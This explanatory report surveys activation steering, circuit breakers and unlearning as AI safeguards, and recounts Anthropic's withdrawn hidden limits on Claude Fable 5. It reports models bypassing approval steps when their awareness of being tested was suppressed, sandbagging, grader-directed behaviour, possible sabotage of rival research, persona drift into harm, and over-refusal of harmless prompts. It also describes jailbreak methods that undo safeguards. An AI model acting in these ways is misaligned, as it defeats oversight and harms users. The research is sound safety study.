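O'Brien and colleagues clamped a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, and compared the effect with that of a system prompt telling the model to consider safety before answering.

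| | No steering | Clamped at 10 | Clamped at 12 | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| General-knowledge questions correct | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| School maths problems correct | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

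Steering clearly increased refusals, but the stronger setting lowered the model's score on the four-choice knowledge test to nearly the 25% expected from guessing. Over-refusal can't explain the drop, because the model never refused a benchmark question. The feature seems to be linked to abilities unrelated to refusal. The system prompt worked better against multi-turn attacks and barely reduced general ability, but it blocked fewer of the single harmful prompts.

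### Steering only when a detector fires

Conditional steering tries to avoid this damage by leaving most prompts alone. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a method called CAST, which uses one vector to recognise a kind of prompt and another to change the model's behaviour. In simplified form,

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + g\,\alpha\,\mathbf{v}, \qquad g = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s(\mathbf{h}) > \theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

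where $s(\mathbf{h})$ measures how closely the activations align with the condition vector and $\theta$ is a threshold. The first half of the method is a probe in all but name, so its misses leave harmful requests unsteered and its false alarms steer harmless ones.

In early tests on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, CAST raised Qwen 1.5's refusal rate from 45.8% to 90.7% on harmful prompts, but only from 0% to 2.2% on harmless ones. For Hermes 2 Pro, a model with little safety training, the rate rose from 19.3% to 83.3% on harmful prompts and from 1.0% to 2.4% on harmless ones. But the harmless test prompts came from the same public collection as the harmless prompts used to build the detector.

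In 2026, Kwon and colleagues tested CAST on other kinds of harmless prompts and found that ordinary maths questions triggered its detector. The table gives the share of school maths problems that two models solved under CAST and three later methods. AdaSteer varies how strongly it steers, SafeSwitch uses a trained probe as its trigger, and ALTSTEER is the team's own method.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
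|---|---|---|
| No steering | 74.6% | 82.9% |
| CAST | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| AdaSteer | 71.8% | 7.4% |
| SafeSwitch | 73.8% | 82.1% |
| ALTSTEER | 74.3% | 83.2% |

AdaSteer did little harm to one model but severely damaged the other's maths performance, so a provider can't assume that a method that works on one model will work on another. SafeSwitch preserved maths performance but cut the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts that Llama answered from 93.6% to 78.8%. Kwon and colleagues were testing rivals to their own method, and retuning CAST's threshold for maths might give a much better result. CAST's failure still shows how much depends on exposing the detector to the right kinds of harmless traffic.

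ALTSTEER steers when the activations, averaged over all layers, point towards refusal. On Llama, this trigger catches 76.5% of harmful prompts, and 95.9% of the prompts it fires on are harmful. The 95.9% is high partly because about 39% of the test prompts were harmful. The published numbers imply false-positive rates of roughly 2.1% on Llama and 0.6% on Qwen. By comparison, Anthropic's latest classifiers flag 0.05% of traffic. In a service with 10 million exchanges a day, nearly all harmless, ALTSTEER would steer about 210,000 harmless exchanges a day on Llama and 60,000 on Qwen.

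Another approach, Kwon and colleagues' AlphaSteer, learns an edit that depends on the input and is meant to be close to zero for harmless prompts. This removes the explicit trigger, but the method still has to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones to avoid affecting the harmless ones.

ALTSTEER also changes what happens after the trigger. Llama's refusals are often a single stock sentence, so the method steers the model first towards refusal and then gradually towards explaining the problem and suggesting something safe. The share of harmful prompts that got a safe alternative rose from 22.4% to 61.1%. However, the model offered about three times as many alternatives overall, and 18.0% of them contained unsafe material, up from 8.6%. These figures imply that unsafe alternatives rose from about 2% of responses to about 13%. For a weapons safeguard, friendlier refusals would not justify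 that increase.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

A provider has little reason to edit activations if adding a sentence to the system prompt has the same effect. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with activation edits on 500 concepts in two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Each method had to detect a concept in text and, separately, make the model include it in its answers. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The team combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, so a fluent answer that includes the concept still scores 0 if it ignores the instruction.

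| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Producing it (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Best fine-tuning method | – | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe's direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |

In the bottom row, a linear probe was among the best detectors, but its direction was one of the worst for steering. To see how this can happen, suppose a model's first activation is the strength of a concept plus some unrelated noise, and the second is the noise alone. The best probe has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second activation cancels the noise. But the concept changes only the first activation, so its direction is (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) would also change the second activation, passing later layers a change unrelated to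 the concept. A probe's success at detection is therefore no evidence that steering along its direction will work.

Sparse autoencoders may steer models better than earlier results suggested. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled the features using the tags users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. Steering then scored close to LoRA, a common form of light fine-tuning, but still below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the comparison favours prompting because developers train models to follow instructions.

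That advantage can also be a weakness in a safeguard, because a jailbreak is another set of instructions and may get the model to ignore the system prompt. It can't directly switch off an edit that software makes to the activations. Lee and colleagues found that CAST generally beat prompting at confining a model to one subject, but O'Brien and colleagues found that prompting worked better than steering against multi-turn attacks. *AxBench* measured how well methods add a harmless concept, which is a different task from withholding dangerous help.

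### Keeping a model in character

Steering has had better results with a model's character than with particular topics. Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors linked character traits to directions in a model's activations, which developers can use to track or suppress those traits. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used similar methods in *The Assistant Axis* to find a direction for a chatbot's default character. They had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and subtracted each model's average activations in those roles from its average when behaving normally.

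The models stayed close to the assistant end of this axis during coding and editing, but drifted away from it in conversations about a user's emotional troubles or the model's own consciousness. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. A topic filter is poorly suited to this problem because people should be able to talk to a model about distress, and because the harm builds up over many turns.

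The researchers countered the drift with activation capping. Since they wanted to keep the component along the assistant axis high, their cap was a floor:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \min(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v}-\tau,\,0)\,\mathbf{v}$$

The edit raises the component to $\tau$ if it is below $\tau$ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The researchers set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of the values in their role-play data, which was close to the average for the normal assistant. Capping one layer did too little, so they capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

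Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 jailbreak prompts that tell the model to play a character likely to comply. It caused no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. This is a far better tradeoff between safety and capability than clamping a refusal feature, probably in part because capping sets a floor, which leaves the activations at many tokens unchanged.

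Capping is still weak protection against an attacker. These jailbreaks worked between 65% and 88% of the time on the unsteered models, so a 60% cut would leave success rates of about 26% to 35%. The team also picked the best settings from a search that used the same jailbreaks and benchmarks, which probably overstates the benefit. Because the jailbreaks all relied on role-play, the test doesn't show how well capping would work against someone who asks for dangerous chemistry without it.

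### Side effects and reliability

A handful of benchmarks can miss changes in behaviour that nobody thought to test. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) looked for these changes systematically in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They defined 67 behaviours, such as being concise, admitting uncertainty and refusing, and found a direction for each in three open models with 4 to 12 billion weights. They then steered along each usable direction at five strengths and used a judge model to score all 67 behaviours.

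Between 33% and 50% of the pairs tested showed a significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 unintended changes for each steered behaviour. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, while random directions moved scores by about 0.007. Much of this came from a shared pattern in which steering made answers either longer and more elaborate or shorter and more clipped. The number of side effects varied by direction. In the smallest model, steering for initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering for the detection of harmful intent affected 9.

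Researchers often check for side effects by measuring the angle between two directions, assuming that steering along one won't affect the other if they are nearly perpendicular. Ong and colleagues found that this angle explains at most 23% of the effects. For example, steering along a direction nearly perpendicular to refusal could still change how often the model refused. The angle can't predict much better than this because it is the same whichever direction is steered, while the effects often differ. In one small model, steering for thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering for disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A better method, which estimates how an edit will travel through the later layers, correctly predicted whether a large side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour in 68% to 78% of cases.

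Steering also fails for some behaviours. Of the 67 directions, 15 in each of two models and 20 in the third didn't reliably change the intended behaviour. Refusal may be too complicated for a single direction to capture. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that even five directions together did not fully capture refusal in general contexts in two small models.

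The same technique can also weaken refusals. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that this can happen by accident when a developer steers for something as harmless as consistent formatting. A provider that steers a model for any purpose would therefore need to repeat its red-teaming on the steered version.

### Steering inside evaluations

Developers also steer models to test them. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) describes suppressing this recognition and checking whether the model's behaviour got worse.

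The company built three vectors from contrasting prompts. One set an AI that behaves differently when observed against one that doesn't, and another set a test against an ordinary conversation. The company subtracted each vector at every layer, scaled to about 1% of the typical size of the activations, which was too weak to noticeably degrade the writing. It also steered with five control vectors built from meaningless contrasts, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it, to see what steering does regardless of content.

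Across 200 test scenarios, one of the three vectors made Mythos 5 mention being tested significantly less often and misbehave more. The clearest increases were in accepting authorisation it couldn't verify and bypassing approval steps. The model often identified the problem in its reasoning but went ahead anyway. It still helped with weapons of mass destruction only very rarely. The other two vectors had smaller and less consistent effects, and some of the control vectors increased misbehaviour by a comparable amount. It is therefore unclear how much of the increase came from suppressing awareness of the test and how much from disturbing the model's activations in general.

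Anthropic ran a similar experiment on an earlier version of Mythos 5 whose activations during training seemed to represent that another model would grade its code. Steering against that representation reduced behavior that appeared to be aimed at the grader, such as drawing attention to the model's good conduct, and also lowered the model's training reward. The steering mainly changed how the model presented its work and left its solutions much the same.

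Steering can also help find abilities that a model conceals. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes an edit that recovered hidden abilities in models trained to underperform unless given a password. Researchers had concluded from an earlier benchmark that steering fails at this task. The new method worked about as well as fine-tuning, but only when researchers chose carefully where to edit. It beat editing random layers by 22 to 45 percentage points. In tests, a prompt sometimes works better than steering. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), telling a model in its system prompt that it was not being evaluated nearly eliminated a marker linked to evaluations, and steering vectors worked less well.

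Much of what makes steering risky in a product matters less in an evaluation, because researchers can compare the steered model with controls and average over hundreds of runs, and no user depends on any single answer.

### Steering as a live safeguard

The best practical argument for steering is that it adds little computation. Capping one layer takes about four operations per activation. For a model with the dimensions of Gemma 3 27B, capping 16 layers would take about 344,000 operations per token, or 0.0006% of what the model already does. But steering leaves less room for delay or error than a probe does. An edit has to happen before the next layer runs, while a probe can fall behind and flag an exchange later. If the serving software mixes up which activations belong to which user, it changes the wrong person's answer.

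Unlike blocking, steering can vary in strength, so a provider could steer gently when a detector's confidence is low and more strongly when it is high. That might suit gradual problems such as persona drift, where a small correction does an innocent user little harm. But *AxBench* found that stronger steering consistently made models worse at following instructions, so steering strong enough to stop a determined attacker may also spoil a legitimate user's answer.

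Steering doesn't always produce a refusal, either. When Lu and colleagues steered models towards the assistant end of the axis, the models usually still engaged with a harmful question but gave a harmless answer. That may suit someone who asked carelessly, but a biologist with a legitimate question could get a vague or subtly worse answer without knowing a safeguard had caused it, and so would have no reason to appeal or look elsewhere. A provider could log each time a trigger fires or a cap takes effect. If it adds the same vector to every request, however, there is no event to log, and the result is much like a lasting edit to the weights.

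A provider whose detector is accurate enough to trigger conditional steering also has simpler options. It can use the same detector to block the answer or hand the request to a weaker model, and can tell the user that it has done so. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting a finished answer may give better quality when generating it twice is practical.

Anthropic's practice reflects this difference between reading activations and altering them. It ran probes on every training transcript during most of Mythos 5's later training, while the experiments that altered activations to study awareness of testing covered 200 scenarios. The current system card describes Fable 5's new live safeguards as classifiers that trigger a fallback or a block. Anthropic replaced an earlier version of one of these classifiers in June 2026.

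## What happened when Anthropic announced hidden limits on Claude Fable 5?

In June 2026, Anthropic named steering as one of the methods it might use to weaken some answers from Claude Fable 5, a public model, without telling the user. It dropped the secrecy a day later, after an outcry among AI researchers. This is probably the closest a large provider has publicly come to using steering as a safeguard in a deployed model, although nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it used steering.

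### The announcement and the reversal

Anthropic released the new model on Tuesday 9 June in two versions with the same weights. Mythos 5 went to a few vetted partners, while Fable 5 had additional safeguards and was open to everyone. Anthropic said in the launch post that requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using one model's output to train another) would trigger a fallback to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Users would see a notice each time. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

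A fourth subject, the development of frontier language models, appeared only on page 13 of the 319-page system card, Anthropic's report on the model's safety tests and abilities. Anthropic would limit Fable's help with tasks such as work on pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure or AI chip design, but would not send these requests to another model. In the original wording, quoted by Willison (2026) in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the company would use "methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", and the limits would "not be visible to the user". Willison believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind.

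Prompt modification changes the text the model reads. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights, often kept separate so that software can turn them on or off for each request. Anthropic also promised to make its "detection methods" more precise, which implies that a detector first selected which requests to limit, as in conditional steering.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those few customers could be large. If they sent 0.1% of all traffic, the limits would affect about 30% of their requests. The share would be lower if they sent more traffic than the average customer, which seems likely for AI developers.

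Objections began within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that they came from open-source researchers and from AI safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while holding others back, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow.

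Anthropic announced late on Wednesday 10 June that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 too, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The company told Maxwell Zeff of Wired, "We made the wrong tradeoff", in a report quoted in Willison's (2026) *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. Nathan Lambert, the open-model researcher who writes Interconnects, thought the change addressed a key concern but did not fully repair the broken trust.

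Anthropic rewrote the description on 11 June, according to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026). Anthropic's apps now send flagged requests to Opus automatically and show the user which model answered. The main API blocks flagged requests and returns the category of the reason, unless the developer has opted in to automatic fallback.

### What Anthropic has disclosed about the hidden version

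Anthropic has not disclosed which of the three methods it used, or whether it combined them. It introduced them with "such as", so it may have used a method it did not name. It has published no count of affected requests to compare with its 0.03% estimate, and no measurement of how much worse the answers became. It said only that it expected "minimal behavioral impact" beyond less effective help with frontier models.

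The revised card no longer names the methods. Section 7.6 refers to "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", which suggests that the model was modified while serving requests, not through a lasting change to the weights everyone used. Steering fits this description, but so would a switchable set of extra weights and perhaps a rewritten prompt.

That section covers model welfare, the possibility that a model has experiences or preferences that matter morally. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in running copies of Mythos 5, which led to apparent distress. The company then tracked distress through outward signs and probes on the model's activations, and found no more of it in the launched version than in the model without the safeguard.

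Anthropic also gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguard and interviewed them about it. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic believes the central ones were resolved by launch. Mythos 5 preferred the visible fallback that replaced the hidden limits, though it still expressed some concerns about it.

The reasoning failures are evidence of a practical problem, whether or not a model can suffer. Anthropic wanted to reduce the model's ability in one area, but its prototypes disrupted the model's reasoning. This resembles the side effects that Ong and colleagues found when they steered smaller models. The launched version showed no extra distress, but that is only weak evidence that Anthropic had fixed the problem, because a model can make subtle mistakes without showing distress.

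### Why hide a safeguard?

Anthropic had separate reasons for limiting this kind of help and for hiding the limit. It limited the help because it worried about speeding up other developers whose safeguards might not match the power of their models. Its terms of service already banned the use of Claude to build competing models, but a written ban does little to stop a company willing to break it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that a spokesperson also cited national security after the reversal, giving the example of foreign adversaries using Claude to optimise their own AI chips.

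The argument for secrecy, as with hiding the flags in self-assessment, is that an attacker who gets no notice can't easily search for a wording that gets through. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) gives the example of boundary-point jailbreaking, a method from the UK AI Security Institute that automates this search. The method repeatedly adjusts prompts according to whether a classifier flags them, and can find universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

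A provider that expects this kind of probing needs a wider safety margin. In a statement reprinted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic said that visible safeguards take time to make robust, but that it could target invisible ones more narrowly and launch quickly "with very few false positives".

Removing the notice makes probing more expensive, but not impossible. Suppose a rival lab has tasks that it can grade automatically, and a hidden limit lowers the model's success rate from 80% to 70%. The lab wants an 80% chance of noticing the drop and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, the number of attempts it needs with each of two wordings is

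$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.8\times0.2+0.7\times0.3)}{(0.8-0.7)^2} \approx 290$$

With a visible notice, the lab would need one attempt per wording. If a hidden limit cut the success rate to 50%, about 36 attempts would be enough to detect it. A hidden limit strong enough to hold a rival back is therefore easier to detect than a weak one.

A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that secrecy mainly deceives ordinary people, since a state-backed developer would learn to recognise weakened answers and treat them as refusals. A well-funded lab could pay for hundreds of attempts, but an academic with one disappointing answer can't tell whether Anthropic weakened it. Another commenter doubts that weakened answers would be easy to recognise for someone who has never seen the model's full-strength work.

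thezvi, who thinks Anthropic was wrong to hide the limits, also points out that every AI company already makes its models worse at some things without telling users. Training a model to avoid violent or sexual material, for example, affects its answers in ways that nobody announces. There is a difference, though. Training changes the model for everyone, so outside testers can find its effects, whereas a conditional limit depends on what a detector concludes about a particular request.

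### The objections to secrecy

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that secrecy would keep users from reporting mistakes and remove much of Anthropic's incentive to fix them. It credits complaints about visible blocks with making the company's earlier classifiers more accurate. Outsiders would also have had to take Anthropic's word that false positives were rare. The post warns that the company could quietly widen the limits, because users who noticed worse answers couldn't tell whether the cause was a broader safeguard or an ordinary decline in the model.

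The limits were especially likely to affect safety research, because much of it involves training models or studying how they work internally, which is close to the work Anthropic wanted to limit. The post describes safety researchers who hesitated to use Fable at all because they couldn't tell whether their projects would trigger the safeguard. Other critics worried that a hidden limit could distort the results of academics who benchmark models.

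A hidden safeguard can make users suspicious of far more requests than it affects. thezvi accepts that Anthropic is entitled to stop rivals from using its model to build their own, but argues that it misjudged the harm this suspicion would do. If the hidden limit affects 0.03% of queries but people worry about 3% of them, the result is worse than a visible fallback on 0.3%. These percentages are illustrative, but the early reaction supports the general point.

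The hidden limits could also have made it harder to detect a risk that Anthropic itself had identified. One risk in the card is that the model might, on its own initiative, undermine research at other AI developers. Anthropic expects that those developers would probably notice through the model's visible reasoning or its "clumsy or inexplicable actions", though it rates this as weak protection. If Anthropic were deliberately weakening the same kind of work, a developer could attribute an inexplicable mistake to the limits, which would make such mistakes less useful as a warning sign. The 11 June changelog records that Anthropic removed a footnote about the alignment of models under the earlier safeguards from this part of the card.

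Anthropic didn't use secret safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, even though a breach there could do more damage. This is odd if secrecy makes a safeguard harder to beat. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* raises this puzzle without resolving it. One possible explanation is that slightly worse answers may be enough to slow a competitor but could still be dangerous if they are about weapons, so a provider has more reason to keep the stronger model from answering questions about weapons at all.

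Steering was attractive here because it left no visible trace, and critics objected to it for the same reason. Anthropic could have kept the steering and added a notice, but the notice would have given attackers the same signal as a fallback to Opus 4.8. Steering would then have had little advantage over sending the request to Opus 4.8, whose abilities Anthropic had already tested.

A provider could rewrite a prompt or switch models without telling the user, just as it could hide steering. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes the original Fable policy as a silent switch to a less capable model, although Anthropic's original wording ruled that out.

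### False alarms after the change

Anthropic warned that visible safeguards would produce more false positives while it improved the classifiers. It asked users to report mistakes through a feedback command in its coding tool, a thumbs-down button on the fallback, or an appeal form for API requests. It has not published a false-positive rate for the frontier-development classifier, so the evidence about that classifier is anecdotal.

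One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reported being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking possibly incorrect mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The work was good enough that the commenter wouldn't have noticed the switch without being told. thezvi quotes another user who found that Fable would help with interpretability research as long as he kept adding "for safety reasons" and never used the word "improve". thezvi presumes such remarks are mostly jokes, but Anthropic feared this kind of probing.

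The other classifiers also flagged harmless requests. On 10 June, Understanding AI triggered a fallback by asking "What is protein?", though Fable soon answered the question normally.

A visible fallback lets testers measure some of its effects. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Anthropic found that Fable 5 hit a safety refusal in 20.9% of trials, after which Opus 4.8 took over. Fable scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8 alone. The refusal rate isn't broken down by classifier, but it helps explain why Fable scored lower than Mythos, which has the same weights. If Anthropic had hidden the safeguard, an outside tester would have seen only the lower score.

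There was little time to collect evidence in June. On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that researchers had bypassed Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic couldn't reliably verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable didn't return until 1 July.

Later updates concerned other subjects. The 85% reduction Anthropic announced in August applies only to biology fallbacks. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reports fewer false positives in cybersecurity than Fable 5 had at launch, but gives no figure for requests about frontier model development.

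## Can a dangerous capability be removed from the weights?

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, one of the methods Anthropic listed for its hidden limits on Fable 5, changes a model's weights instead of its activations. Developers change weights to teach a model to refuse, to disrupt its internal processing when it begins a harmful answer, or to remove the dangerous knowledge. Changes made after training have mostly proved reversible by anyone who can train the model further. Keeping hazardous text out of the training data is much harder to reverse, but a user can still supply the missing facts.

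### Teaching a model to refuse

Refusal training changes what a model writes and leaves its knowledge in place. In the simplest version, the developer pairs each harmful request $x$ with a written refusal $y$ of $T$ tokens, then trains the model to make that refusal more likely:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Each token of the refusal adds 2.3 to the loss if the model gives it a 10% probability, and 0.05 if the model gives it a 95% probability. Developers also train models on people's preferences between answers, with much the same aim.

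This loss does not depend on what the model knows about the subject, so a jailbreak only has to make the refusal unlikely. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3 8B, a refusal-trained model from Meta. It complied with 12.4% of harmful requests when asked plainly and 84.9% when the attack supplied the start of the answer. The model's refusals seem to depend heavily on the first few words of its answer.

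### Small add-on weights and direct edits

Ordinary fine-tuning can adjust every weight in a model. LoRA, the light form of fine-tuning mentioned earlier, freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds:

$$W' = W + BA$$

A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, together they have 131,072 weights, less than 0.8% as many. A provider can keep this adapter separate or add it to $W$ permanently, in which case running the model takes no extra computation. Someone who wants to undo a safeguard can also use LoRA and train just as few weights.

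A developer can also calculate a change to a matrix directly, without training. Suppose $W$ produces part of a model's activations and $\mathbf{v}$ is a direction of length 1 that stands for an unwanted behaviour. Steering would subtract the component along $\mathbf{v}$ at every token. A single edit to the matrix has the same effect on that matrix's output:

$$W' = W - \mathbf{v}(\mathbf{v}^{\top}W) \quad\Rightarrow\quad W'\mathbf{x} = W\mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{v}\cdot W\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}$$

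With $\mathbf{v} = (0.6, 0.8)$, the edit changes an output of (3, 1) to (1.44, −1.08), as steering did. It can therefore have the same side effects.

A narrower edit, $W' = W + \mathbf{a}\mathbf{b}^{\top}$, changes the output for an input $\mathbf{x}$ by $(\mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{a}$. The edit has a large effect only on inputs that resemble $\mathbf{b}$, so it suits changing a single fact. But virology consists of many facts, and Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *The WMDP Benchmark* that most earlier methods for erasing knowledge targeted particular facts or training examples rather than whole subjects.

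### Making harmful processing break down

The circuit breakers that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024 disrupt the activations that lead to a harmful answer. The idea is that an attacker can word a request in countless ways, but the model has to represent the harmful content to write it.

Their main method, representation rerouting, trains LoRA adapters on harmful text and ordinary conversations. For models that already refuse harmful requests, the team often removed the request and kept only the harmful answer, because the request would have triggered a refusal instead of the processing they wanted to disrupt.

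If $\mathbf{h}(x)$ is the original model's activations and $\mathbf{h}'(x)$ the adapted model's, the two parts of the loss are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(\mathbf{h}(x_s), \mathbf{h}'(x_s))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \lVert \mathbf{h}(x_r) - \mathbf{h}'(x_r)\rVert$$

where $x_s$ is harmful text and $x_r$ is ordinary text. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If the original activations are (3, 4), changing them to (4, 3) still gives a loss of 0.96, while changing them to (−4, 3) gives 0. The retain loss penalises any change on ordinary text. At step $t$ of $T$, the total is

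$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

Training therefore starts with rerouting alone and ends with equal weight on both.

On Llama 3 8B, the average success rate across plain requests and nine kinds of attack fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. The model's score on a conversation benchmark fell only slightly, from 8.05 to 8.00. Attacks that supplied the start of the answer now succeeded only 3.3% of the time.

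A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% success rate against circuit-breaker models with an attack that changes the numbers representing the input. Zou and colleagues had recorded at most 15.7% for an attack of this kind. A chat user can't carry out this attack, and Schwinn cautions that the result may not transfer to realistic attacks. Still, the result suggests the original tests overestimated the method's robustness.

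### Unlearning with RMU

Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model's weights. To measure whether it works, Li and colleagues wrote 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need but leave out the most sensitive details. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses at random would get about 25% right.

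The team also introduced RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. It picks a random direction $\mathbf{u}$ before training and keeps it fixed. Averaged over tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\lVert \mathbf{h}'(x_f) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\underbrace{\lVert \mathbf{h}'(x_r) - \mathbf{h}(x_r)\rVert^2}_{\text{retain}}$$

where $x_f$ is hazardous text, $x_r$ is ordinary text and $c$ sets how large the misdirected activations should be. With $\mathbf{u} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $c = 10$, the target for every hazardous token is (6, 8). A token at (1, 2) has a forget loss of 25 + 36 = 61, and training pulls it towards the target whatever it originally meant. Later layers then receive a large vector with little information about the text. RMU measures this loss at one layer and changes the weights of only three.

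| Model | Biology questions | Cybersecurity questions | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi 34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Probes trained to recover the answers from the unlearned models' activations did only slightly better than guessing. An automated jailbreak that worked on the original Yi model within 50 steps still failed on the unlearned one after 2,500 steps, but this test covered only one question from each of two subjects.

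The general-knowledge averages don't show the sharp drops in scores for introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need. Li and colleagues didn't apply RMU to chemistry because they were unsure the benefit would justify the loss. They also suspected that RMU, which changes three layers, might obscure knowledge more than remove it.

### How the 2024 methods have fared

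Later fine-tuning experiments support that suspicion. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied nine unlearning methods to three open-weight models from 2026. They then fine-tuned the resulting models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions with the life-science material removed. The table shows the results for RMU.

| Model and subject | Original | After RMU | After further training |
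|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2% | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4% | 37.4% | 82.0% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9% | 29.2% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6% | 27.5% | 40.6% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9% | 35.7% | 51.2% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8% | 26.8% | 35.7% |

The extra training can't have taught Qwen3.5 or Intern-S2 that much biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. In four of the six cases, at least one other method ended with a lower score than RMU, but none worked in every case. With PDU, for example, Intern-S2 ended at 40.1% on cybersecurity, but its biology score went from 54.8% back up to 82.7%. Some methods barely lowered the biology scores in the first place, and others ruined the model. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict hazardous text as badly as possible, cut Qwen3.5's biology score to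 25.0% but also cut its general-knowledge score from 82.4% to 28.1%.

Circuit breakers have a similar weakness. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid them. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard by accident.

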